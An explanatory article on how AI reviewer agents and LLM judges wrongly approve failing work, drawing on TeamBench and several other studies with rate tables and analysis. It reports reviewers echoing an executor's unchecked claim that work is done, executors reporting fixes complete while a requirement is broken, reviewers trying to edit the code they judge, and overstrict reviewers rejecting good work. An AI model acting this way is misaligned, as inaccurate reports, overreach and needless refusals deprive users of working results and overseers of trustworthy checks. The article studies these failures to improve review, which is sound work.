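# False acceptance by AI reviewers of agent work, and its effect on LLM-judged team scores

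## What does it mean for a reviewer to accept failing work?

A reviewer makes a false acceptance when it passes work that does not meet the requirements. Developers often build teams of AI agents in which one agent, the reviewer, reads another's work and returns a verdict of pass or fail. Each agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a command line, until it finishes a task. Language models also score the results on some benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. A model in this role is called a judge, and it can make the same error.

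To call an acceptance false, evaluators need a reference standard to compare the verdict with. For software, this is usually a script that runs fixed tests on the finished files. For work that a script can't check, such as an essay or a page design, it is usually labels from human experts.

### A bug fix and three agents

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each task among three agents. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit files or run commands. The Executor can do both, but it sees only a short brief and depends on the Planner's messages for the rest. The Verifier, or reviewer, reads the full requirements, the finished files and the Executor's test logs. It cannot run anything itself, and it is instructed to pass the work only when every requirement is met. Each agent runs in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, so the limits on access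 do not depend on a model obeying its prompt.

Suppose such a team is asked to fix a web shop that accepts discount codes a day after they expire. The job has ten requirements. One is that the shop must refuse expired codes. Another is that the discount function must still return the total as a whole number of cents, because the billing program reads that number. The Planner passes on the expiry requirement but leaves out the one about cents. The Executor corrects the faulty date comparison, but while tidying the function it changes the result from 1799 to 17.99. It tries an expired code, sees the shop refuse it, and reports that the bug is fixed. The reviewer reads the corrected comparison and the log of the successful trial, then writes "pass". After the team submits the work, the benchmark's script runs ten checks, one for each requirement. Nine succeed, and the check for cents fails because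 the function returns 17.99 instead of 1799.

The bug is gone, but the approval is still false because the requirements covered more than the bug, and the reviewer could see them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same rule in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from Python projects, where a fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and no working test has broken. The guide also separates the transcript, the record of everything an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state it left behind. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In the discount example, the reviewer relied on the Executor's account of one trial, while the script tested the function itself.

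### Reviewers, judges, scripts and human auditors

A reviewer's verdict changes what the team hands in. In an engineering post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic describes a team of a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it against several criteria. If the work fell below the threshold on any criterion, that stage of the build failed and the generator got a detailed list of faults to repair. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but explained them away and approved the work, so the faults stayed in.

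Two TeamBench tasks show how much a reviewer's verdict can affect a team's score. In the first, a project in three programming languages would not build. The reviewer rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the team finished with a full score, compared with 0.45 for a single agent with every permission. The second task was to fix a bug in the Django web framework. The reviewer asked for an extra safeguard on a patch that would have raised the score, and the Executor over-corrected and broke one of the original tests. That team scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a team without a reviewer.

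A judge is outside the team, and its verdict affects only the reported score. Benchmarks use judges to decide whether a task is complete or to rate how well the agents planned and communicated, which they call a coordination score. If a judge passed the discount patch, the patch would stay as it was and the published score would be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the extreme case, in which a judge calls every response correct and so reports a perfect score whatever the true accuracy. An evaluator who discovers that a judge was lenient can rescore the old runs, but rescoring can't undo the effect of a lenient reviewer, because the team never made the repairs that a rejection would have prompted.

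A deterministic grader is a script that runs fixed checks and always returns the same result for the same input. It is usually outside the team, as in the discount example, but a developer can also put one inside. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a team built this way, in which Python assertions and language-model reviewers check each subtask. If any check fails, the subtask goes to a coordinator for error handling. When an assertion fails, the executing agent gets the exact error message, while a failed language-model review comes with written advice on what to change.

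Human auditors use their knowledge of the field to check a sample of the work, or of the verdicts on it, but they are slow. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked language models for feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They estimate that labelling the feedback from five of those models took 200 person-hours. Anthropic therefore advises developers to use scripts where possible, language models where necessary, and people sparingly to validate the other two.

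### The two-by-two table

An evaluator measures a reviewer by collecting its verdicts, applying the reference standard to the same submissions, and counting the four combinations of verdict and reference result. The counts below are invented.

| | Meets the standard | Fails the standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Reviewer rejects | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

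All the basic rates come from these cells, and they differ mainly in what goes under the fraction line.

| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all submissions that meet the standard | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | Share of failing work that the reviewer approves | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| False rejection rate | Share of good work that the reviewer rejects | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
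| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the standard | (70 + 8) / 100 | 78% |
| Share of approvals that are correct | Share of approved work that meets the standard | 70 / 82 | 85% |

Publications use different names for these measures. Statisticians call the base rate "prevalence" and the share of approvals that are correct "precision" or "positive predictive value". *E-valuator* (2025) calls the false rejection rate the "false alarm rate", because its alarm warns that an agent has failed. "False positive" is the easiest of these terms to misread. It means a false acceptance if "pass" is the positive result, but in a study of rule violations, a violation may count as positive, which makes a false acceptance a false negative.

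### Failing work approved, and approved work failing

Twelve submissions in the table are both failing and approved. They make up 60% of the failing work and 15% of the approved work. The 60% is the rate at which the reviewer approves failing work, which Kim and colleagues put at 49% for the reviewers in their teams. The 15% is the share of approved work reaching the user that is failing, and it depends as much on the agents that did the work as on the reviewer.

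If the same reviewer, with the same two error rates, moves to harder tasks where only 40 of 100 submissions meet the standard, it approves 35 of the 40 good ones and 36 of the 60 bad ones. Its false acceptance rate is still 60%, but just over half of what it approves is now broken. Medical tests show the same effect. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test that detects 90% of sick people and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones. The share of its positive results that are right drops from 82% when half the population is ill to 19% when 5% are. A developer who tries out a reviewer on easy tasks and then moves it to hard ones should expect a similar drop in the share of approvals that are correct, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same.

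Evaluators need particular care when they choose the proportion of failing work themselves. *Biostatistics* describes a blood-sugar test that researchers tried on 510 presumably healthy people and 70 diabetics. Of the 105 positive results, 56 (53%) came from diabetics. That percentage can't be applied to an ordinary clinic, because the researchers had fixed the proportion of diabetics in advance. Likewise, an evaluator who mixes 50 sound patches with 50 sabotaged ones can report a reviewer's false acceptance rate, but not how likely an approved patch is to be sound in ordinary use.

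Some published rates use yet another denominator. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value? (2026)*, a reviewer checked 229 episodes from a set of retail tasks. Of the 137 that failed the reference standard, the reviewer rejected 83 and accepted 54, a false acceptance rate of 39%. The paper reports a "false-pass rate" of 21% because it leaves out six accepted episodes in which the agent had not claimed to be finished, then divides the remaining 48 by all 229 episodes, including those that met the standard. Both figures are correct, but the 21% is not comparable to TeamBench's rate.

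### Accuracy and the reviewer that always passes

A program that approved every submission in the first table without reading it would be right about all 80 good ones and wrong about all 20 bad ones. Its accuracy would be 80%, two points higher than that of the table's reviewer, which caught eight of the bad submissions, but its false acceptance rate would be 100%. When most of the work is good, accuracy depends mainly on the easy verdicts, the ones on good work.

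Data from Jain and colleagues come close to this case. They had 14 language models judge feedback on student programs and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false acceptance rates were above 75%. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, and one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, for an accuracy of roughly 82%. Of these three judges, the one that approved everything would therefore rank first by accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro last.

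Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose a different summary figure, the plain average of the share of good work approved and the share of bad work rejected. Each share is calculated within its own column of the table, so the mix of good and bad work doesn't affect the result. A judge that always passes work gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. The judge with rates of 96% and 25% gets about 60% and Gemini 2.5 Pro gets about 69%, which reverses their ranking.

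Collot and colleagues prefer a single average to two separate rates because an evaluator choosing between two judges can find that each is better on a different rate. But the average gives both errors equal weight, and within a team they rarely do equal harm. A false rejection leads to another round of work and sometimes the loss of a good solution, as with the Django patch, while a false acceptance ends the work with the failure unfixed. A developer deciding whether to keep a reviewer therefore needs to see both rates.

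### Binary and partial scores

The table classifies each submission as good or bad, which requires a rule for combining ten test results into one. Under binary scoring, also called all-checks-pass scoring, a submission succeeds only if it passes every check. Partial scoring awards the fraction of checks passed. TeamBench's graders produce both scores, and the tasks that Kim and colleagues wrote themselves have a median of ten checks. The discount patch would get 0 under binary scoring and 0.9 under partial scoring.

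Over a whole benchmark, each task i gets a score s_i between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two totals for N tasks as:

Partial = 100 × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

Binary and partial-credit scores can differ widely. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks in desktop and web applications, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial completion for its largest model. The tasks the model did not complete therefore still earned about 41% of the available credit on average. A reviewer of such an agent's work would see many partly finished tasks.

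The false acceptance rate does not measure how unfinished the work is. In the first table, it would be 60% whether the 12 wrongly approved submissions each missed one check of ten or nine, but a user would find the first batch nearly done (mean partial score 0.9) and the second nearly worthless (0.1). People approve near misses too. When Kim and colleagues had human teams do TeamBench tasks, all 11 teams certified their own work as passing. When the script later graded that work, the median partial score was 0.83 and none of it passed, although the true number of passes may be higher because the re-run could not fully reproduce one of the tests.

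The false acceptance rate also depends on the evaluator's pass mark. Suppose that nine of the 12 wrongly approved submissions, and three of the eight rightly rejected ones, failed only one of the ten checks. If the evaluator lowers the pass mark to nine checks, only eight submissions still fail, and the reviewer approved three of those. The false acceptance rate drops from 60% to 37.5%, even though the reviewer's verdicts are the same.

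Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several parts, reasoning that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is sensible for tracking an agent's progress, but it is a poorer guide to whether work is fit to release, since the customer gets no refund in either case. A plain fraction of checks passed also gives every check the same weight. The discount patch passes nine of ten checks, but its one fault would make a billing program that expects cents charge 18 cents for a basket worth 17.99.

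## How often do reviewers inside agent teams approve work that a script rejects?

In TeamBench's main experiment on reviewers, a script rejected 778 submissions, and the reviewers approved 384 of them, or 49.4%. The rate ranged from 36% to 77% depending on the reviewing model. The overall rate drops to 22% if runs without a reviewer verdict count as rejections. In a later study, stronger reviewers that could run code approved 45% to 78% of wrong patches that had already passed one set of tests. Some reviewers make the opposite error and reject much of the good work.

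### The role-mixing experiment

Kim and colleagues tested whether the model that works best in one role also works best in the others. They used three compact models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini-3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. They tried every assignment of these models to the roles of Planner, Executor and reviewer, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 teams. Each team attempted the same 25 tasks three times, each time with a different random seed. The seed changes details such as field names and the location of the bug, but not the task's structure. This gave 27 × 25 × 3 = 2,025 runs, and each model was the reviewer in 675 of them.

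The containers matter for this measurement because they keep the reviewer from changing the work it judges. In a separate study, Kim and colleagues compared teams with containers to teams whose roles existed only in the prompt. Reviewers tried to edit the code 256 times in the prompt-only teams and 72 times in the teams with containers, where the attempts could not succeed. The two kinds of team had pass rates of 42.7% and 40.5%, which were too close to tell apart. A reviewer in a prompt-only team may therefore approve code that it partly wrote, and this cannot be detected from the pass rate.

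At the end of each run, the reviewer wrote its verdict to a file and the script graded the finished work as pass or fail. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 had both a verdict and a script result to compare.

### Verdicts against the script

| Reviewer | Good work approved | Failing work approved | Good work rejected | Failing work rejected | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
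| GPT-5.4 Mini | 117 | 157 | 4 | 275 | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 140 | 0 | 93 | 60.1% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 70 | 87 | 16 | 26 | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| All three | 285 | 384 | 20 | 394 | 49.4% | 6.6% |

Most of the errors were false acceptances. The reviewers rejected only 20 of the 305 good submissions but approved about half of the failing ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that current reviewers "return pass by default" under these conditions. That describes Gemini-3 Flash well. It approved 81% of the good work and 77% of the failing work, for a balanced accuracy of 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The description fits GPT-5.4 Mini less well, which rejected 275 of 432 failing submissions while wrongly rejecting four good ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%.

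As Kim and colleagues point out, the pooled rate of 49.4% depends on how many verdicts each model contributed. GPT-5.4 Mini, the strictest of the three models with failing work, judged 432 of the 778 failing submissions. If the three models had equal weight, the average would be 58%. For a developer who uses only one model, the row for that model is more useful than the pooled rate.

Of the 669 submissions the reviewers approved, only 285 (43%) met the standard. This share was similar for all three reviewers, at 43% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 41% for Haiku 4.5 and 45% for Gemini-3 Flash. But Gemini-3 Flash judged a much easier mix of work, as 43% of the submissions on which it gave a verdict met the standard, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5 and 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini. If each reviewer had kept its error rates but judged a mix with the pooled base rate of 28%, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's approvals would have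 been correct, compared with 39% of Haiku 4.5's and 29% of Gemini-3 Flash's.

### Runs without a verdict

In the other 942 runs, almost half of the total, the reviewer left no valid verdict. Kim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the software that runs the team, runs that exceeded their time limit, and reviewers that had not finished their turn. They excluded these runs from the 49.4%, so it measures how many of the verdicts delivered on failing work were wrong.

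They also calculated the rate with each missing verdict counted as a rejection of failing work. This gives 384 false acceptances in 1,720 failing runs (778 with a verdict and 942 without), or 22.3%. This figure is an estimate of the share of all failing work that a reviewer expressly approved, and it applies to systems that block any work without an approval. If a system instead releases work when the reviewer has crashed, the 942 runs also reach the user, bringing the total to 77% of the failing work.

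The 22.3% rate is calculated as if all 942 runs without a verdict failed the script, which is nearly true. The published pass rates of the 27 teams add up to about 354 passing runs, but only 305 had a verdict, so about 49 of the runs without one must have passed. Excluding those 49 raises the rate to 384 / 1,671, or 23.0%. The runs without a verdict were not a random sample. About 5% of them passed, compared with 28% of the runs with a verdict, perhaps because a team that hits an error or a time limit often leaves the work unfinished.

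Missing verdicts were also far more common with some reviewers than with others. In the last column below, runs without a verdict again count as failed.

| Reviewer | Runs without a verdict (of 675) | False acceptance rate, verdicts only | False acceptance rate, missing verdicts as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 122 (18%) | 36.3% | 28.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 344 (51%) | 60.1% | 24.3% |
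| Gemini-3 Flash | 476 (71%) | 77.0% | 14.8% |

Counting missing verdicts as rejections reverses the order of the reviewers. Gemini-3 Flash approved the largest share of the failing work it judged, but it appears strictest under this count because it gave no verdict in most of its runs. A reviewer that crashes has not judged the work, so the 22.3% is not evidence that reviewers tell good work from bad better than the 49.4% suggests.

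Kim and colleagues' third figure is the share of all runs in which the review step went wrong in any way, which was 66.5%. The 2,025 runs included 384 false acceptances, 20 false rejections and 942 missing verdicts. A developer could use this figure to judge whether the review step is reliable enough to run unattended, but most of the failures were missing verdicts rather than poor judgement.

### Precision and limits

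The published 95% confidence interval for the 49.4% false-acceptance rate is 45.9% to 52.9%. Kim and colleagues print 1,083 beside it, but the interval is based on the 778 failing runs, since only a failing submission can be falsely accepted.

The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats those 778 runs as independent. They come from only 25 tasks, or about 31 failing runs per task, and a fault that is hard to see in one run is likely to mislead reviewers in the other runs of that task as well. Statisticians allow for such clustering by multiplying the variance by

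1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. With m = 31 and a ρ of 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance is four times as large and the interval twice as wide, from about 42% to 56%. Even the wider interval leaves the main result standing, but it would not support fine distinctions, such as whether the true rate is above or below one half.

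The reviewers' job was also difficult because, unlike the script, they could not run the code. A reviewer has to work out by reading whether a function returns 1799 or 17.99, and if the Executor never tested that case, the logs don't show the result. All three models were their makers' cheaper, compact versions, and each has since been followed by a stronger or larger model.

Kim and colleagues describe the protocol as single-pass, meaning that work goes from Planner to Executor to reviewer without a longer exchange. However, the notes to their cost table include Executor steps in repair rounds that the reviewer triggered, so some teams evidently had a chance to fix rejected work. Each run has only one verdict file, so a fault that the reviewer caught and the Executor then repaired would probably appear in the table as good work approved, not as failing work rejected. If so, the 49.4% covers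 only failing work that remained at the end of the run and leaves out faults that reviewers had helped to repair earlier.

Some apparent false acceptances may be cases where the script wrongly rejected correct work. On the tasks whose scripts passed an audit, the false acceptance rate was 38.7%.

### Teams with the reviewer removed

A reviewer that approves half of the failing work can still be useful if its rejections do more good than harm. Kim and colleagues tested whether the reviewer helped in a separate ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They ran 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role. Removing the reviewer raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points, while adding the Planner to a team of Executor and reviewer raised it by 2.4 points.

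False acceptance cannot explain the gain from removing the reviewer. When a reviewer approves failing work, the team hands in the same work it would have without a reviewer. Approving everything would therefore waste money but not lower the score. The lost points must come from runs in which the reviewer did something else, such as requesting a change that made the work worse, as with the Django patch, or using up time that the Executor needed. Gemini-3 Flash was a poor choice of reviewer in this respect. In the role-mixing experiment it rejected 18.6% of the good work, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and none for Haiku 4.5, and it could barely tell good work from bad, so many of its requests for changes would have been misplaced.

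Kim and colleagues sorted the 155 tasks by a single agent's score. The full team scored 15.7 points higher than that agent on the fifth of tasks where the agent scored lowest, and about 10 points lower on the fifth where it scored highest. They attribute the drop to reviewers that interfered with nearly finished work. That may be right, but chance would produce part of the same pattern. Some tasks are in the top group because the single agent had a lucky run, and a second attempt at them would score lower on average, with or without a reviewer.

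The ablation shows that one weak reviewer did harm, but it does not establish that reviewers do harm in general. The role-mixing results suggest that the choice of reviewer matters, since teams with GPT-5.4 Mini as reviewer had the highest average pass rate.

TeamBench's leaderboard is a wider comparison in which one model fills all the roles on 90 tasks. The score is the share of tasks that pass every check. The table leaves out four small open-weight models, which failed mainly because they could not use the tools correctly.

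| Model | Without reviewer | With reviewer | Difference in tasks passed (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.3% | 37.8% | +4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 24.4% | 28.9% | +4 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 25.6% | 28.9% | +3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.0% | 22.2% | +2 |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash Lite | 17.8% | 17.8% | 0 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 27.8% | 25.6% | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 27.8% | +19 |
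| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1% | 28.9% | +25 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 appeared to improve greatly with a reviewer, but probably because something went wrong in their team runs without one. Working alone from only the short brief, Haiku 4.5 passed 28 of the 90 tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 25. With a Planner to relay the full requirements, but no reviewer, Haiku 4.5 passed one and Sonnet 4.6 passed six. A Planner's messages might occasionally confuse an Executor, but they are unlikely to explain drops this large, and none of the larger models from the other companies showed a similar drop.

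One possible cause is the verdict file. The default script fails any run without a valid one, and in a team without a reviewer no agent has permission to write it. Kim and colleagues noticed that several models also failed to write the file when working alone, so they count a run as a pass if only the file is missing. This rule should remove the distortion from the column without a reviewer. Either it missed some runs of these two models or they had another problem, and the published results do not show which, so it is safest to leave both models out of the comparison.

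For the other seven, results were better with a reviewer in four cases, the same in one and worse in two. No difference is larger than six tasks. In the role-mixing experiment, 28.9% of the team-task pairs changed result from one seed to another, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Gemini-3 Flash did slightly worse with a reviewer, as in the ablation, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether reviewers help in general.

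### Stronger reviewers that can run code

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, lifted two of TeamBench's restrictions by letting reviewers run commands and write their own tests. They also used newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each model reviewed the same 90 patches, which other coding agents had written for bug reports from the Django project. The reviewer got the bug report and a copy of the code with the patch applied, but had no internet access, so it could not look up the official fix. It was told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, not for style.

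All 90 patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, so the benchmark would have counted them as solved. To find out which were correct, Shen and colleagues used a stricter test set, SWE-ABS, and then rechecked each label against written rules. They labelled 55 patches wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every patch once at each of three effort settings (low, medium and high), which control how much work it does before answering.

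| Reviewer | Wrong patches approved (of 55), low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected (of 35), low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The false acceptance rates, from 45% to 78%, are no lower than those on TeamBench. The false rejection rates are only 6% to 20%, so these reviewers also leaned towards approval. Shen and colleagues count the 15 unusable verdicts among the 810 reviews as not approved, which makes little difference to the rates.

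A false acceptance rate depends on the failing work in the sample, so two reviewers can be compared fairly only on the same submissions. In TeamBench, the failing work includes anything a team hands in, however badly broken. In this study, by contrast, every wrong patch had already passed one set of tests, so the faults that are easiest to find were gone before the reviewer started. The reviewer that checked retail tasks, with a false acceptance rate of 39%, faced yet another kind of failing work. The differences between these rates therefore don't show that stronger models and the ability to run code bring no benefit.

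The labels from the stricter tests are also open to doubt. After the reviews, Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5, one of the three models under test, judge whether each bug report called for the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the report required that behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches and did not require it for 32. Another 14 were unclear, and three had no failing test. A reviewer that approved one of the 32 may have read the report correctly. On the 23 patches that remain without them, the false acceptance rate at high effort is 35% for Opus 5.5, 39% for Sonnet 5.5 and 48% for Haiku 5.5. Of the six patches where the requirement was clear, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each approved only one at medium or high effort. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, and no person checked Opus 5.5's judgements, but the results suggest that good reviewers miss much less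 when the requirement is explicit.

Even with the original 55 labels, the reviewer was somewhat useful. Shen and colleagues found that 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones, so a developer who accepted them all would have 83.3% sound patches. Of the patches that Opus 5.5 approved at medium effort, 90.9% were sound. This cuts the faulty share by a little under half, at an average cost of about nine cents per review. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes an agent system with such a review step, but Shen and colleagues still conclude that none of the nine settings is a strong gate.

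The study measures the quality of reviewers' verdicts, but not their effect on a team. The agents that wrote the patches never saw the reviews and had no chance to fix their work. The results also come from a single project, and the models may have memorized some of its official fixes during training.

### Reviewers that reject too much

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned lenient language-model reviewers into harsh ones by changing what they had to read. They collected 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to fix bugs in Python projects, 101 of which failed the official tests. The six reviewers, all using smaller or earlier models than GPT-5.4, could answer "accept", "reject" or "uncertain", but could not run code.

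When the reviewers saw only the patch, they accepted almost everything. The smallest, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, accepted all nine patches in a trial set, though each left out part of the required work. A patch shows only what the agent changed, so reviewers can't tell from it alone what is missing. Guo and colleagues then organised the material for the reviewers into the changed code, the requirements and an unverified list of what might be missing. On 122 further attempts, 90 failing and 32 good, the six reviewers now rejected between 28% and 70% of the failing patches, but also between 19% and 75% of the good ones.

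The rejection rates for failing and good patches rose together, and in most cases they were nearly equal. GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the failing patches and 62% of the good ones. Llama-3.1 rejected 70% of the failing patches and 75% of the good ones, so its rejections were, if anything, weak evidence that a patch was good. The reviewers rejected more patches without getting much better at telling good ones from failing ones. A developer who looked only at the false acceptance rate would have seen a large improvement. When Guo and colleagues gave the reviewers the results of the official tests instead, two reviewers classified all 122 attempts correctly, but a team working on a new bug has no official tests.

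So they also tried a version that a developer could use, with automatic checks first and Llama-3.1 reviewing whatever the checks left undecided. It rejected 76% of the failing patches, but also 21 of the 32 good ones. The reviewer caused 19 of those 21 mistakes.

A similar problem arises when agents write the checks themselves. *Veritas* (2026) reports a test of ten set-ups in which an agent writes a checker for a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The researchers ran each checker on the task's reference solution, which the official tests accept, and on damaged copies of it. The checkers accepted 30% to 45% of the reference solutions in nine of the set-ups and 52% in the best one. The checkers did better on the damaged copies that the official tests reject, rejecting 63% to 94% of them.

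Part of that strictness comes from how missing verdicts are counted. *Veritas* counts a missing verdict as an error whatever the correct verdict was, so an agent that never delivers a working checker adds to the false rejections. On TeamBench, a missing verdict is either left out of the rate or counted as a correct rejection. For the same crashes, the first method would make reviewers look too strict, and the second would make them look more careful than they are. Comparing two published rates therefore requires knowing how each study counted runs that produced no verdict.

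Language models that check code against a written description can also be too strict, rejecting correct code and proposing fixes it does not need. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls this overcorrection. To catch these errors, a program runs the original and the "fixed" version on the same tests. If both pass and produce the same outputs, the program changes the rejection to an approval.

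## Why do reviewers approve failing work, and what makes them catch more of it?

Reviewers approve failing work when they lack evidence of the fault, when they rely on another agent's account of the work, or when they lean towards approval regardless of the evidence. Writing automated checks before the work starts is among the more promising remedies. On one set of hard programming tasks, this cut the false acceptance rate from 100% to 39%, but the system then rejected about half of the correct solutions.

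### Three patterns in TeamBench's false acceptances

Kim and colleagues inspected the 384 false acceptances in their role-mixing experiment and found three recurring patterns. In an "optimistic verdict", the reviewer approves the work, typically in a single line, without looking at the Executor's evidence. Haiku 4.5 did this most often. In an "echo verdict", the reviewer repeats the Executor's claim that the work is complete without checking it against the requirements. This was most common with Gemini-3 Flash. In the third pattern, the reviewer tries to edit the code instead of judging it. They don't report how many false acceptances fit each pattern, so it is unclear which matters most.

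Only the third has a simple technical remedy, which is to deny the reviewer write access. In the comparison of prompt-only and container teams, this reduced attempts to edit but did not measurably change how many tasks the teams passed.

Kim and colleagues relate their findings to MAST, a list of 14 ways agent teams fail that Cemri and colleagues (2025) compiled from 1,600 records of teams at work. Three of the 14 concern verification: stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, and checking incorrectly. Kim and colleagues classify the 49.4% false acceptance rate as checking too little or not at all, and the false rejections as checking incorrectly. But a reviewer can also accept failing work after checking every requirement, if it misreads the code. That reviewer needs a test result, whereas one that skipped the logs has to be made to open them.

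### Evidence the reviewer does not have

A reviewer can avoid all three patterns and still approve failing work. In the discount example, the reviewer read both the code and the log, but the Executor had never tried the case that failed. Measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that such gaps are common. Across 792 runs of 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained on average 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, such as field names and limits, while the Executor's commands and their output contained only 24%. An Executor can meet a requirement without typing its exact terms, so the 24% understates how much information got through. Still, a reviewer that cannot run code will often find nothing in the logs about the requirement it must confirm.

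Permission to run code removes this obstacle but may not change the verdicts much on its own. Shen and colleagues' reviewers had that permission and still approved about half of the wrong patches, even at high effort. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, one team's general reviewer could run Python scripts and test suites, and was given each subtask's instructions to judge the result against. On 74 hard programming tasks, the team's final solutions failed the official tests 53 times, and the published error rates imply that the reviewer approved all 53.

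By contrast, when Guo and colleagues gave reviewers the official test results, two of the reviewers classified every attempt correctly. These studies used different models and tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of running code, but they suggest that tools help a reviewer mainly when it is clear what to test.

### Checks written before the work starts

The system that *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes, called VeriMAP, moves the decision about what to test from the reviewer to the planner. It works in four steps:

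1. The planner, GPT-4.1 in the main experiment, divides the task into subtasks and records which ones need the output of others.
2. For each subtask, it specifies the names and formats of the outputs and writes the checks. It writes Python assertions for anything a program can test and plain-language criteria for the rest.
3. An executor, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, does the subtask without seeing the overall task.
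4. If any check fails, the executor tries again with the error messages in hand. If it has used up its attempts, three by default, the planner writes a new plan from the record of the failure.

The experiments compare VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with two teams that use VeriMAP's planner and executor. One team has no reviewer, and the other has the general reviewer described above. The table shows the share of tasks each solved.

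| Data set | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Team without reviewer | Team with general reviewer | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programming) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
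| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP did best on all five sets, but its lead over the single agent was sometimes small, at two of the 500 Olympiads problems and three of the 74 programming tasks. The result also depends on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP fell 10 to 14 points behind the team with the general reviewer on MultiHopRAG. Nearly all the checks for that data set are plain-language criteria, which a language model has to apply.

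The published figures for wrong verdicts show how much of the gain came from better reviewing. They appear to be percentages of all tasks, since the general reviewer's false acceptances on BigCodeBench-Hard (71.6%) and its team's correct solutions (28.4%) add up to exactly 100%. Dividing false acceptances by the share of failing tasks, and false rejections by the share of correct tasks, gives the error rates below. HumanEval is omitted because its published false acceptances outnumber its failing tasks.

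| Data set | False acceptance rate, general reviewer | False acceptance rate, VeriMAP | False rejection rate, general reviewer | False rejection rate, VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 84% | 97% | 18% | 6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 100% | 39% | 0% | 53% |
| GSM8K | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads | 92% | 94% | 5% | 2% |

The rates are high partly because they were measured after all the retries. A rejected result goes back for another attempt, so most of the remaining failures are ones the reviewer approved. VeriMAP had fewer failing results than the other teams, but outside BigCodeBench-Hard it gave the user almost no warning about its failures.

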